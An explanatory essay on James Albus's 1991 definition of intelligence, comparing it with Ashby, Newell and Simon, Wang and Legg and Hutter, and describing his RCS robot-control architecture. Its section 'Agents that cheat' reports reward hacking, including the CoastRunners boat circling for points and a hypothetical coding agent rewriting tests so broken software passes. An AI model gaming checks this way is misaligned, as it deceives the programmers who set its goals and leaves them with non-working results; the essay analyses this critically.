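# James Albus's 1991 definition of intelligence as appropriate action in an uncertain environment

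## Albus, his 1991 paper and what the definition says

James Albus (1935–2011), an American engineer who built control systems for robots, defined intelligence in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (1991) as "the ability of a system to act appropriately in an uncertain environment". He considered an action appropriate if it increases the probability of success, and defined success as achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. Albus proposed this as a working definition to guide research, not as a record of how people use the word. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists it among eighteen definitions by AI researchers.

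### Robots and the cerebellum

Albus trained in physics and electrical engineering and worked for NASA until 1973, designing electro-optical systems for more than fifteen spacecraft. He then joined the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory that became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. By 1991 he was chief of its Robot Systems Division.

While still at NASA, Albus had published a theory of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. He later told the story in NIST's *A New Approach to Manipulator Control*. Experiments by John Eccles and others in the 1960s had revealed a resemblance between the cerebellum and the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and Albus based a model on this resemblance in 1971. David Marr had published a similar model in 1969, and the two became known as the Marr-Albus model.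 In 1975 Albus turned his version into a controller for robot arms, the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller (CMAC).

A CMAC module uses a command from a higher level and feedback from sensors to select a set of memory locations, then adds up the numbers stored there to get its output, such as the drive signal for one joint. During training, a teacher supplies the desired output, and the module corrects the selected locations according to the error. Similar inputs share many locations, so what the arm learns about one reach carries over to nearby ones. If the command changes, though, the same sensor readings can produce a quite different movement. NIST credits this work with providing the conceptual foundation for the Real-time Control System (RCS), the layered architecture in which each level breaks a command from above into simpler commands for the level below.

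Under the 1991 definition, actions are judged as they are in a control hierarchy, where a movement is right or wrong only relative to a command that comes from somewhere else.

### What the paper was for

Albus began his paper by surveying the fields that could contribute to a theory of intelligence. Neuroanatomists were mapping the brain's pathways, control theorists had a precise understanding of stability under feedback and noise, AI researchers had made progress on planning and rule-based reasoning, and roboticists were working on navigation and obstacle avoidance. Each field had a large literature, but Albus thought they lacked "a general theoretical model of intelligence" to tie them together, and he wanted one that covered animals and machines in the same terms. His complaint was partly practical, because results in the separate fields had not led to a comparable improvement in anyone's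 ability to build intelligent machines. He wrote that "even a common definition of terms would represent a major step forward".

Albus's paper is set out like a mathematical treatise, with definitions, axioms, theorems, hypotheses and conjectures, but he uses some of these labels in unusual senses. His axioms are, as usual, statements he assumed without proof. But he called a statement a "theorem" if he felt existing logic or evidence could show it to be true, whether or not anyone had yet done so. A hypothesis is a statement that future research probably could demonstrate, and a conjecture is one that might be demonstrable. He proved few of the theorems and mostly supported them with informal discussion. One theorem is that natural intelligence results from natural selection. Another is that intelligence comes in degrees, which depend on the system's computing power, the sophistication of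 its algorithms, and the information and values in its memory. These are broad empirical claims, and calling them theorems doesn't make them better supported. In his conclusion, Albus acknowledged that the theory was "only an outline" and "far from complete", and that much of it was hypothesis and argument from analogy.

Unlike the theorems, the definition is something Albus stipulated "for the purposes of this paper", and no experiment could refute it. One can still ask whether it is useful, and he supplied some tests. He argued that a useful definition must not be limited to behavior that nobody understands. If it were, a machine would stop counting as intelligent as soon as an engineer explained how it worked. The definition should also cover everything from an insect to an Einstein, and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer that anyone could ever build. His examples include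 a robot spot-welding a car body, a duck landing in a high wind, a pride of lions pulling down a wildebeest and a person baking a cake.

### The definition, part by part

The word *system* lets the definition cover everything on that list. It doesn't refer to brains, language or consciousness, and it can apply to a group, such as the lions, as well as to an individual.

The definition requires a system to act. Albus held that intelligence requires, at a minimum, the ability to sense the environment, make decisions and control action. Higher levels of intelligence involve recognizing objects, keeping a world model (an internal best estimate of the state of the world) and planning ahead. The definition offers no way to assess a reasoner whose conclusions never affect anything outside itself.

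Albus did not explain *uncertain* when he gave the definition, but much later in the paper, in a list of quantities an intelligent system might compute, he described uncertainty as a lack of confidence, and confidence as an estimate of the probability of being correct. On that reading, the uncertainty is in the system's knowledge. The duck in the high wind suggests that the world itself is unpredictable, so better knowledge could only partly reduce the uncertainty. The definition fits both readings. Without any uncertainty, every action would be sure to succeed or sure to fail, and acting appropriately would only require picking one that succeeds.

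Appropriate action is "that which increases the *probability of success*". Increases it compared with what? Write S for success, *a* for the action and *b* for the alternative against which one judges it. The action is then appropriate when

P(S | *a*) > P(S | *b*).

Albus did not specify *b*, and the choice affects which actions count as appropriate. Many clumsy but well-directed actions qualify if *b* is doing nothing, but only a single best action can qualify if *b* is the best of the other available actions. Choosing at random would be a natural middle option, but the paper's wording does not single it out. Albus also did not say whether he meant the system's own estimate of the probability or the real chance as a well-informed observer would judge it. A robot with a poor world model could do what looked best by its own estimate and lower its real chance of success.

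Albus defines *success* as "the achievement of behavioral *subgoals*" that support the system's *ultimate goal*. This means an observer can check for success in reasonable time. A squirrel that jumps for a branch and lands on it has succeeded, and the observer doesn't have to wait to see whether it leaves descendants. But the observer must also judge whether the subgoal supports the ultimate goal, and the definition includes no procedure for doing that.

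Albus then added that both the ultimate goal and the criteria of success "are defined external to the intelligent system". For machines, designers, programmers and operators typically set them. For animals, the ultimate goal is the propagation of genes, and natural selection sets the criteria of success. Under this definition, a system is judged on how well it pursues its goal, whatever that goal is. The same motion by a welding robot can be appropriate on Monday and inappropriate on Tuesday because an operator has changed the job. More oddly, what an animal itself wants matters only as a means to reproduction.

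### Other wordings

The paper contains several more definitions, and they are not equivalent. The shortest is in the abstract, where intelligence is "that which produces successful behavior". Suppose the duck comes in at the best angle the wind allows and a gust tips it over anyway. The landing failed, so it shows no intelligence by the abstract's definition, but the approach was still appropriate by the main definition because it improved the duck's chances. The two definitions can give different results for a single landing, but they should mostly agree over many, since a duck that keeps improving its chances will land well more often. Taken literally, the abstract's wording also includes causes of success that nobody would call intelligence, such as strong wings.

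The abstract is probably best read as shorthand, because elsewhere in the paper Albus kept probable success and actual success separate. His architecture includes the variables "success-expected", which can stand for the estimated probability of success, and "success-observed", the degree to which the system met its goals plus the benefit it got from doing so. The system compares the two to find out whether a task went better or worse than planned, which would make no sense if they were the same thing.

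Just before his main definition, Albus gave two versions tied to particular disciplines. For control theory, he suggested that intelligence might be a knowledgeable "helmsman of behavior" that integrates knowledge and feedback into a goal-directed control system, which makes plans and acts effectively on them. This version includes knowledge, feedback and planning, which the main definition leaves out. An insect meets it only if the wiring of its nervous system counts as a kind of plan. Albus would have accepted that, since he supposed in his conclusion that simple brains represent planning implicitly in their connections.

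In the psychological version, intelligence is a way of behaving that serves one end for every individual, "maximizing the likelihood of propagating its own genes". This version again refers to probability, but maximizing it is a much stronger requirement than increasing it. The goal is also fixed, which excludes machines. Albus also described a system that integrates emotion with perception, reason and behavior, so that it is a "caring" system as well as a planning one. The main definition includes none of this, and genes come up again only under the rule about outside goals, where propagating them is the ultimate goal of living creatures.

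In a paper on planning and problem solving, Albus (1979) had suggested that weighing the costs and benefits of future actions, imagining goals and planning sequences of actions toward them might serve, at least in part, as a definition of intelligence. By 1991 he defined intelligence by the effect of action on the chances of success, and these internal processes had become part of his theory of how a system improves those chances. The later scheme still includes imagining goals, as long as they are subgoals.

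### Ashby, and Newell and Simon

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), built a definition around appropriateness decades before Albus. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he began with puzzles. Someone who works out how many apples John has in his sack has selected one number from all the possible numbers, and a child who names an object in an intelligence test has selected one word from all the words. Ashby suggested it was "not impossible" that what people call intellectual power is equivalent to "power of appropriate selection". He was firmer in *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), where he wrote that the intelligent processes par excellence are the goal-seeking ones, "those that show high power of appropriate selection".

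Ashby's version includes a baseline and a way to measure selection, both of which are missing from Albus's wording. Ashby was concerned with appropriate selection "to a degree better than chance", which fills the gap that Albus left at *b*. Selection can also be measured in information. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* illustrates this with a search for one particular atom among the roughly 10^73 in the visible universe (Ashby's figure). A searcher who tested a million atoms a second would need so many centuries that the number would not fit across the page. A searcher who could ask each second which half of the remaining atoms held the target would need about 242 questions, or just over four minutes. Ashby concluded that the capacity to receive and process information limits the intelligence of both people and machines. Albus named computing power and stored information among the things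 that determine degrees of intelligence, but his definition itself contains no such limit.

In another respect Ashby's notion is wider, because a correct answer is a selection whether or not anyone acts on it. In the Principia Cybernetica Web dictionary entry *Intelligence*, the communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff lists "selecting a successful course of action out of all possible ones" as one case among several, and Albus's appropriate action fits that case. Ashby reasoned that a regulator, meaning a system that holds things to a goal, can arise only by surviving natural selection or by being produced by another regulator. Albus similarly named natural selection and human designers, but as the sources of goals.

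Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came closer to his phrasing in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), their 1975 Turing Award lecture. The lecture is best known for the hypothesis that a physical symbol system, roughly a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. To make that testable, they had to describe intelligent action without mentioning symbols. They described it as behavior "appropriate to the ends of the system" and "adaptive to the demands of ...", in any real situation and within some limits of speed and complexity. Albus similarly defined intelligence by what a system does, then argued separately, in a "theorem", about the elements it must contain.

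Newell and Simon's definition differs from Albus's in scope and standard. They wanted to cover the range of intelligence seen in human action, whereas Albus wanted a scale that included insects. Their standard was behavior that suits the system's ends, with no explicit mention of probability. They were also less definite than Albus about where those ends come from. Earlier in the lecture they said that we measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve "stated ends" in the face of difficulties, which implies that somebody states them, but they gave no general rule.

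None of this shows that Albus took his definition from either source. His 65 references include a paper on the Soar architecture that Newell co-wrote, but not the 1976 lecture or anything by Ashby. These omissions are weak evidence that he reached the definition independently, because he warned that his references only supported specific points and did not represent the literature.

Influence in the other direction is better documented. *Defining Intelligent Control* (Antsaklis, 1993), the report of an IEEE Control Systems Society task force, begins its general account of intelligent systems with Albus's definition, almost word for word. Albus contributed a section that repeats the definition and his rule that goals come from outside. Yet the report's main text lists "autonomy in setting and achieving goals" as an important characteristic of intelligent control systems. This is compatible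 with Albus's rule if the task force meant only subgoals, but hard to reconcile with it if they meant anything more.

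## Testing the definition on cases: luck, thermostats, learning and goals

### A game with two coins

Albus's definition rests on a comparison of probabilities, and a simple game shows how much depends on the parts he left open. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a player who repeatedly guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show zero, one or two heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise.

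With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so "always one" wins half the rounds. Someone who guesses at random wins a third of them. That stays true for any coins, because a random guesser has a one-in-three chance of naming whatever comes up. Legg and Hutter add that zero or two may be the better guess if the coins are biased enough, but they give no figures. With two biases invented for illustration, the chances of winning a round are:

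| Guess | Fair coins | Heads 70% of the time | Heads 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Always one | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Always two | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An appropriate action increases the probability of success. With the 80% coins, every guess does that compared with not playing, even "always zero", but only "always two" does compared with random guessing. A player who switches from "always zero" to "always one" wins eight times as often but still does slightly worse than random guessing. The 70% coins separate two stricter standards, because "always one" and "always two" both beat random guessing there, but only "always two" beats every alternative.

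Random guessing looks like the natural baseline here, and Ashby used chance in the same way, but it is less helpful outside games. A duck that moved its muscles at random would crash, so almost any coordinated approach to the water would pass the test. Asking how much an action raises the chances of success would be more informative than asking whether it raises them at all. Albus thought intelligence comes in degrees, but he didn't tie them to the size of the increase.

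The other open question is whose knowledge determines the probabilities. Suppose a player using the 80% coins is 90% sure that they are fair and gives the remaining 10% to the true bias. By that player's estimate, "one" wins about 48% of the time and is the best guess. Someone who had studied the coins would put the figure at 32%. If the first few tosses all come up double heads, each one multiplies the odds in favor of bias by 2.56 (0.64 divided by 0.25), and after three in a row the player should switch to "two". Until then, "one" was the best guess by the player's estimate, even though the real odds favored "two".

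Neither standard is satisfactory alone. If the definition used only the player's own estimate, someone convinced that zero was lucky would be acting appropriately by guessing it forever. Using only the real odds would penalize a careful player for not knowing something the evidence did not yet show.

### Luck

Another of Legg and Hutter's examples helps to choose between these standards. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn, handing the note to the player for a yes and keeping it for a no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have tried both answers and settled on yes. But the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern might say no and survive, through what Legg and Hutter call "dumb luck".

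If intelligence is whatever produces successful behavior, as in the abstract of Albus's paper, the dim player showed more of it. Legg and Hutter conclude the opposite: an intelligent agent doesn't have to succeed every time, but it should take the actions that one would expect to be most likely to succeed. Albus's main definition can agree with them only if "probability" means probability given the evidence the player had, competently weighed. The sensible answer is appropriate on that evidence, but anyone who knew about the gun would put the chance of surviving after answering yes at zero.

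On that reading, the careful player's first three guesses in the coin game were appropriate, and the believer in lucky zero was wrong all along because nothing in the tosses supported the belief. Albus didn't state this reading, but his definition needs it. The reading fits a little awkwardly with his view that stored information makes a system more intelligent. A player who had heard about the gun would say no and live, but most people would call that player better informed rather than cleverer.

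Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, takes a similar view of failure in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. He treats adaptation as an attempt to be judged by the system's past experience, so a change of behavior can be adaptive even if it makes things worse. But he also holds that the future is not guaranteed to resemble the past, or even to follow a known probability distribution. If so, in some situations nobody can say what the probability of success is, and Albus's definition doesn't determine which actions are appropriate.

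Luck matters less when a task can be repeated. In 12% of rounds with the 80% coins, a random guesser wins and a player who always guesses two loses, but over a hundred rounds the random guesser will almost never come out ahead. Testers can therefore treat a long record of success as good evidence of appropriate action. Legg and Hutter want intelligence tests to work this way, rewarding an agent, on average, for preferring the simplest explanation that fits its observations, even though that policy sometimes fails.

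### Thermostats

Albus's definition includes thermostats, as he intended. A thermostat senses the temperature, decides whether the heating should be on or off, and controls it, so it meets his minimum requirements for intelligence. Its environment is uncertain because somebody may open a window at any time. The thermostat makes the room more likely to stay at 20 degrees, the temperature the householder chose. A timer that switches on the heating at six every morning also makes a warm room more likely, so only the separate requirement to sense the environment excludes it.

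Wang judges working definitions by four requirements, which can help decide whether a thermostat should count as intelligent. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew them up when he was trying to define probability. A definition should be similar to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. Wang doesn't mention Albus in the draft of his paper, so the judgments of Albus's definition below are this report's own.

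Under his similarity criterion, Wang wants a definition that fits an ordinary human being and leaves room for animals, groups and machines. Albus's definition easily does both. But Wang warns that the broadest possible definition would be "vacant and trivial", and he notes that most people don't consider a sorting program intelligent. He sees a dilemma in defining intelligence as the ability to solve problems: either every problem counts and AI becomes another word for automation, or only problems that need a human mind count and each one stops counting once a machine solves it.

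Albus ruled out the second option by insisting that a behavior can be intelligent even if people understand it. That leaves him with something close to the first option, which Wang objected to in an earlier book chapter, *The Goal of Artificial Intelligence* (2006), writing that "if everything is intelligent, then the concept becomes empty".

Albus has a reasonable reply. His definition excludes a brick, which neither senses nor decides. Even a concept that applied to everything could be useful, as temperature is, because some objects are hotter than others. Wang partly allows for such differences of degree, because he describes most animals and machines as either not intelligent or much less intelligent than people. He also accepts that a good working definition may be counterintuitive, as Einstein's concepts of space and time were.

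But temperature can be measured with a thermometer, whereas Albus's definition provides no way to measure how far apart a thermostat and a bee are on his scale of intelligence. Wang's second requirement, exactness, means that if intelligence is a matter of degree, the definition should give guidance on how to determine the degree. Albus did avoid defining intelligence with vaguer words such as "mind" or "consciousness", which Wang advises against because they don't draw a sharp line between intelligent and unintelligent systems. But Albus didn't explain how to combine the factors that, in his view, determine degrees of intelligence. This seems a more serious problem than including the thermostat on the scale at all.

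Albus's definition is simple, but its fruitfulness is harder to assess, because Wang expects a working definition to separate the features a machine must reproduce from those it can do without. On its own, Albus's definition excludes very little, since it allows any mechanism that improves the chances of success. An engineer gets more guidance from his further "theorem" that intelligence has four elements: sensory processing, world modeling, behavior generation and value judgment.

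Wang grants that the requirements can conflict and that researchers will weight them differently. He wanted to find out what conventional software lacks, so he needed a definition that excluded it. Albus wanted one theory for both bees and welding robots, so a narrow definition would have been useless to him. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, praised Wang's article as thoughtful but argued for a wider definition of the field.

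### Learning and instinct

Wang argues that conventional software lacks adaptation. He defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment despite having "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the problems it faces. Such a system has limited processing power, and it must respond in real time and accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. The opposite of intelligence is then "having a constant and invariant ability", which Wang identifies with instinct in animals and computation in computers. By this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not intelligent, and neither is an insect that acts purely on instinct.

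Albus held that a system can be intelligent without learning, and needs learning only to become more intelligent. He defined learning as consolidating short-term memory into long-term memory and then behaving differently because of what one remembers. He assumed that many creatures can behave intelligently by instinct, without having learned anything.

Albus's case for this starts from the function of the brain, which he considered "first and foremost a control system". Its main job is to produce successful behavior, such as finding food, avoiding danger and attracting mates. All brains do some of this, even the tiniest insect's, but only the most recent and highly developed ones show any sign of abstract thought. An individual can gain knowledge of how to act through learning and a species through evolution, while machines get it mostly from engineers and programmers. If intelligence means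 acting appropriately, the source of that knowledge shouldn't matter.

Many researchers disagree with Albus and consider learning essential to intelligence. The AI researcher Roger Schank equated intelligence with getting better over time. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, calls adaptation or learning "an indispensable property of intelligence".

In the coin game, suppose one player has a fixed instinct to say "two", while another starts with "one" and learns from the results. With coins that land heads 80% of the time, the instinctive player wins 64% of the time from the first round, and the learner needs a few rounds to catch up. If the coins are replaced with a pair that lands tails 80% of the time, the instinctive player's winning rate drops to 4%, while the learner eventually gets back to 64%. Instinct can handle uncertainty about the next toss when the odds are stable, but not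 uncertainty about the odds themselves. Albus's phrase "an uncertain environment" covers both, so under his definition the value of learning depends on the kind of uncertainty a system faces.

Wang would accept most of this. He says that an instinctive system is usually simpler and more efficient in a fairly static environment, that intelligence has the advantage in environments that change but not too quickly, and that neither works in a completely unpredictable one. He and Albus largely agree on how well instinct and learning perform, and disagree mainly about which of them should be called intelligence. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) replied to Wang in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggesting that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role in the definition, partly because this is closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. That would bring Wang's definition somewhat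 closer to Albus's.

Time is a harder problem for Albus's definition, because learning often means accepting worse results now for better ones later. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 points and the second has 36. The explorer doesn't catch up until round 640. Which agent acted appropriately depends on how long the game lasts, and Albus's definition sets no time limit. He did recognize the value of exploring, which he said improves success in hunting and establishing territory, but an evaluator who looked only at the first 80 rounds would see the explorer repeatedly passing up points.

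Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. A child may learn faster but will make mistakes that an adult would avoid. Legg and Hutter favor the speed of learning, because they think solving a hard problem immediately shows experience, while solving it eventually might only take a long run of trial and error. For Albus, the adult is more intelligent, because intelligence grows as knowledge accumulates. His answer seems right for deciding whom to trust with a difficult job today, but it is less helpful for predicting who will be better in twenty years.

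### Goals from outside

All these comparisons assume that the goal is already given. The rules set the goal in the coin game, and under Albus's definition something outside the system always sets it. For living creatures, he took the ultimate goal to be gene propagation. Legg and Hutter, discussing how to validate intelligence tests for animals, remarked that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring.

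They weren't criticizing Albus, and his main definition can be partly defended. It is about how much a creature's actions improve its chances, not how many descendants it leaves. Bacteria are numerous largely because they divide quickly, which has little to do with choosing well. Albus also claimed that more intelligent animals do better only "all else being equal", and he was comparing members of the same species. But without a baseline, we can't compare what a bacterium gains by its actions with what a person gains.

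Human beings are a more awkward case. Someone who decides not to have children and devotes her life to mathematics does badly by the standard of gene propagation, however good her theorems are. Yet Albus wanted his definition to include whatever enables people to play the violin and write poems. The definition judges actions by whether they serve the goal now. Albus could say that these abilities exist because they once helped people to reproduce, or because they still bring status and attract mates, but that would explain only where the abilities came from.

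The psychologist Robert Sternberg avoids this problem by letting people choose their own goals. In a passage that Legg and Hutter quote, he defines intelligence as "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain", within your social and cultural setting. The mathematician does well by this standard, but so does anyone who wants very little. A man who wants only to sit in his chair succeeds by doing so, and Sternberg's wording gives no reason to rank him below the mathematician.

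Hideyuki Nakashima, a Japanese AI researcher, moved further from Albus by defining intelligence as the ability to process information properly in a complex environment. He held that nobody fixes the criteria for "properly" beforehand, and that the system acquires them by processing information. This fits much of human life, since people often discover what counts as doing well only after they have started. But a system that develops its own criteria could end up with ones it happens to meet, and an observer would need another standard to notice. Albus's external goals provide one that suits factory robots very well, though it suits people rather badly.

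Legg and Hutter worried instead that building a fixed goal into an agent would limit it to that goal, so they proposed a reward signal. The agent always tries to get as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns it, so a tester can set a new task by changing what is rewarded. Under Albus's rule, an operator can similarly give a robot a new job. With either method, though, the signal or score may not match what the people who set it up wanted.

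### Agents that cheat

AI agents sometimes exploit this gap. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), from the AI company OpenAI, describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It did this instead of finishing the race, and still outscored human players on average.

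Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair some software until it passes a set of tests, and the agent rewrites the tests so that the broken software passes. The agent has met the criterion for success, which was passing the tests, but not the goal, which was working software. Albus left both a machine's goals and its criteria for success to the people who build and run it, but he didn't discuss what counts as appropriate action when the two conflict.

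Albus defines success as achieving subgoals that support the ultimate goal. Passing the altered tests doesn't support the goal of working software. As the programmer would want, cheating therefore doesn't count as success, and an action that makes it more likely isn't appropriate.

Albus's treatment of animals could support the opposite verdict. He defined success for them as whatever natural selection favors, with no separate intention behind it. If training an AI model is the equivalent process, then success for the model is whatever training rewarded, and an agent that got good scores by cheating during training would be acting appropriately when it cheats again. Albus didn't object to deception in general either, since he thought that "intelligent use of deception" improves a prey animal's chances of escape. But the agent is deceiving the programmer who set its goals, whereas a predator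 doesn't set its prey's goals.

The first verdict is a better reading of the definition, because under Albus's rule people set a machine's goal, not a training process. But finding a loophole can take a good model of how the grader works, and most people would call that clever, even while objecting to it. Under Albus's definition it doesn't count as success at the programmer's goal, although the same behavior would count as intelligent if the goal were to get a high score. An evaluator who looked only at the passed tests would give the agent a perfect score, so the evaluator has to state the goal, and check separately whether the agent achieved it, before using the definition to compare agents.

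## The control architecture behind the definition and attempts to measure intelligence

The definition sets a standard for action but doesn't explain how a system could meet it. Albus spent most of his 1991 paper on that explanation, which he based largely on RCS.

### Four elements and a planning loop

Albus divided an intelligent system into four elements. Sensory processing compares sensor readings with expected ones and uses the similarities and differences to recognize objects and events. World modeling keeps the world model up to date and can simulate what would happen next. Value judgment estimates the costs, benefits and risks of situations and plans, and how reliable each piece of information is. Behavior generation selects goals, breaks tasks into subtasks and sends commands to the motors or muscles.

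Planning is a loop through three of these elements. Suppose a robot has to carry a part across a workshop. Behavior generation proposes the shortest aisle. The world model has a record of a cart parked there and predicts a long wait, so value judgment gives the plan a low score. Behavior generation then proposes a longer aisle, which the world model predicts will be clear. Behavior generation carries out the plan with the highest score.

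Once the robot is moving, a part of behavior generation called the executor repeatedly compares the robot's position with the plan and issues commands to reduce the difference. If a subtask fails, the executor switches to a prepared emergency routine while the planner works on a replacement plan.

A system can also plan without searching through possible actions, by using a library of ready-made plans with rules for when to use each one. Albus regarded instinct as a library of this kind. He thought success at complex tasks usually depended more on stored knowledge than on sophisticated planning. For example, most cooks follow recipes rather than reason about combinations of ingredients, and people of ordinary skill can make steel by a method that took humanity millennia to discover.

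Albus called it a theorem that intelligence has these four elements. But his scale of intelligence includes thermostats and insects, which have no obvious world model. For insects, he again answered that their wiring represents such a model implicitly. One could similarly say that a thermostat's setting is a value judgment and its wiring a very crude world model. This reasoning protects the theorem but makes it hard to test, since an investigator could credit almost any well-behaved system with all four elements.

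### Why the layers differ in speed

RCS repeats these elements at several levels, and each level makes its own plan for the task it receives from above. The seven levels in the 1991 paper cover times from 3 milliseconds to one day. Albus (1994), in *A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Systems Design*, illustrated the idea with a factory:

| Level | What it plans | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
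| 7. Shop | Sorting orders into batches | Days |
| 6. Cell | Sending batches to workstations | Several hours |
| 5. Workstation | Coordinating the machines in a workstation | Several minutes |
| 4. Equipment | A machine's sequence of movements | About a minute |
| 3. Elemental move | A path that avoids collisions | A few seconds |
| 2. Primitive | Smooth acceleration along the path | 300 milliseconds |
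| 1. Servo | The motion of individual motors | 30 milliseconds |

The servo level sends a new command every 3 milliseconds. Each higher level runs about ten times slower than the one below it, though this ratio is less consistent near the top.

Albus took the main reason for this spacing from control theory, where nested feedback loops tend to become unstable unless their bandwidths, roughly how fast they can respond, differ by about a factor of ten. If two loops of similar speed control a robot arm, the upper loop can detect that the arm hasn't reached its target and command more movement while the lower loop is still carrying out the previous command. The arm overshoots, the upper loop commands it back, and the arm starts to swing. If the upper loop is ten times slower, the arm has mostly settled before the next correction.

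Layers also make planning manageable. A day contains 28.8 million intervals of 3 milliseconds, and no planner could search every combination of motor commands. Albus suggested that a planner might look only about ten steps ahead at its own level. With ten options at each step, there are 10^100 possible plans of a hundred steps. A planner that chooses ten large steps, and then ten small ones within each, compares only about 10^11 sequences. It could miss a good plan that doesn't divide neatly into large steps, but it might finish in time.

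These arguments support spacing the levels widely but don't determine how many there should be. Albus chose 3 milliseconds because it was fast enough to reproduce the quickest human reflexes, and he called one day an arbitrary choice. He thought insects might have only two or three levels and adult humans more than seven.

The layers also complicate Albus's rule that goals come from outside. Each level gets its goals from the level above, which fits the rule, but the top level has nothing above it, and he said the system selects its long-range goals there. The rule still holds if these are subgoals of an ultimate goal that somebody else has set.

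### Updating the world model

A planner can predict the results of its actions only as well as its world model allows, so the system has to decide how much to change the model when a sensor disagrees with it. For an object that the system expects to stay still, Albus's rule amounts to

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate),

where

K = Ks × (1 − Km).

Ks is the system's confidence in the sensor reading and Km is its confidence in the model's prediction, both between 0 and 1. The full formula has two more terms for expected changes, such as those caused by an object's motion.

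Suppose a robot estimates that a wall is 10 meters away, but its sensor reads 12. If Ks is 0.9 and Km is 0.5, then K is 0.45 and the estimate moves to 10.9 meters. The mismatch also lowers Km, the system's confidence in its model. If Km falls to 0.2 and the sensor reads 12 again, K rises to 0.72 and the estimate moves to about 11.7 meters. When readings match predictions, confidence in the model grows and later readings have less effect.

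In the previous section, the definition worked best if "probability" meant probability given competently weighed evidence. This formula is the closest Albus came to a rule for weighing evidence, but it isn't always a good one. K is 0.09 whether both confidences are 0.9 or both are 0.1, so in either case the robot would move its 10-meter estimate only to 10.18 meters. Albus compared his method to a Kalman filter, the standard engineering technique for combining predictions with noisy measurements. A Kalman filter that considered the prediction and the reading equally reliable would move the estimate halfway, to 11 meters. Albus left open which statistical method to use for calculating the confidences, so a careful engineer could correct for this.

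A system that is completely confident in its model has a K of zero and ignores its sensors. Albus recognized a related danger in perception. Once his system has identified an object, other identifications are less able to replace the first, which helps the system track the object through noise but can also make it see only what it expects. Such a system could choose the plan with the best estimated chance of success and still act badly, because its estimate no longer depends on the evidence.

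Uncertainty also affects what the system does next. It can point its sensors at an object it is unsure about, or pursue a promising goal cautiously when its confidence is low.

### Probability of success and size of benefit

The definition of appropriate action mentions only the probability of success, but the value judgment element also takes into account how much the system could gain or lose. Suppose plan A has a 0.9 chance of a benefit of 10, and plan B has a 0.6 chance of a benefit of 30. Both use the same resources, and neither brings any benefit if it fails. If any benefit counts as success, A is more likely to succeed. But if value judgment multiplies each benefit by its probability, which is the usual method, A scores 9 and B scores 18.

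Under the 1991 wording, both plans could be appropriate, since each improves on doing nothing. Albus sharpened the conflict in 1994 by adding that an intelligent system acts to maximize the probability of success. This adds the comparison missing from the original definition by requiring the system to choose the best available option, and it also requires the system to choose A.

Changing the criterion of success, which Albus allowed people outside the system to set, solves this problem in some cases but not in general. If the operator requires a benefit of at least 20, A can never succeed and B is the right choice. But a plan C with a 0.65 chance of a benefit of 21 would be more likely than B to meet the requirement, although its expected benefit is only 13.65. The ranking can still differ from the ranking by expected benefit because a yes-or-no criterion doesn't measure how far a benefit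 exceeds the threshold.

A better answer is to look at the ultimate goal. A squirrel that needs 30 nuts to survive the winter should take a 0.6 chance of getting 30 over a 0.9 chance of getting 10, because it would starve with only 10. Benefits then matter because they affect the probability of later success. This works reasonably well for animals, whose ultimate goal in Albus's theory is to propagate their genes. It is less convincing for a factory whose goal is to earn as much as possible, because no single event counts as success.

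Albus seems to have noticed that the probability of success isn't all that matters. He described three influences that might compete within one part of the brain. The most basic is to eat something if it smells good. A more sophisticated one is to wait until success is most probable, and the most sophisticated is to consider all the options and their long-range consequences. His definition is worded like the second, but the planning loop he designed is closer to the third.

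### The robots that used RCS

NIST added the elements of the architecture gradually, over four versions that Albus described in 1994:

| Version | Main addition | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| RCS-1, mid-1970s | Commands combined with sensor feedback | A robot arm that followed objects using vision |
| RCS-2, early 1980s | Separate sensory processing | An experimental factory, an Army cargo-handling robot and a land vehicle |
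| RCS-3, late 1980s | A world model and an interface for operators | Undersea vehicles and a design for a space station robot |
| RCS-4, in development in 1994 | Explicit value judgment | Intended for vehicles on battlefields, deep underwater or on other planets |

When Albus published his theory in 1991, the existing versions of RCS had no separate value judgment element. He explained that for simpler jobs, the planning methods often contained these judgments implicitly, or human operators supplied them. That is a sensible way to build a factory robot, but the earlier machines therefore couldn't be used to test the complete architecture.

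The systems were often incomplete in other ways too. The RCS-2 design had eight levels. NIST built six of them, and two of the experimental factory's workstations fully implemented five. In a later workstation for removing rough edges from metal parts, a person still clamped the parts in place.

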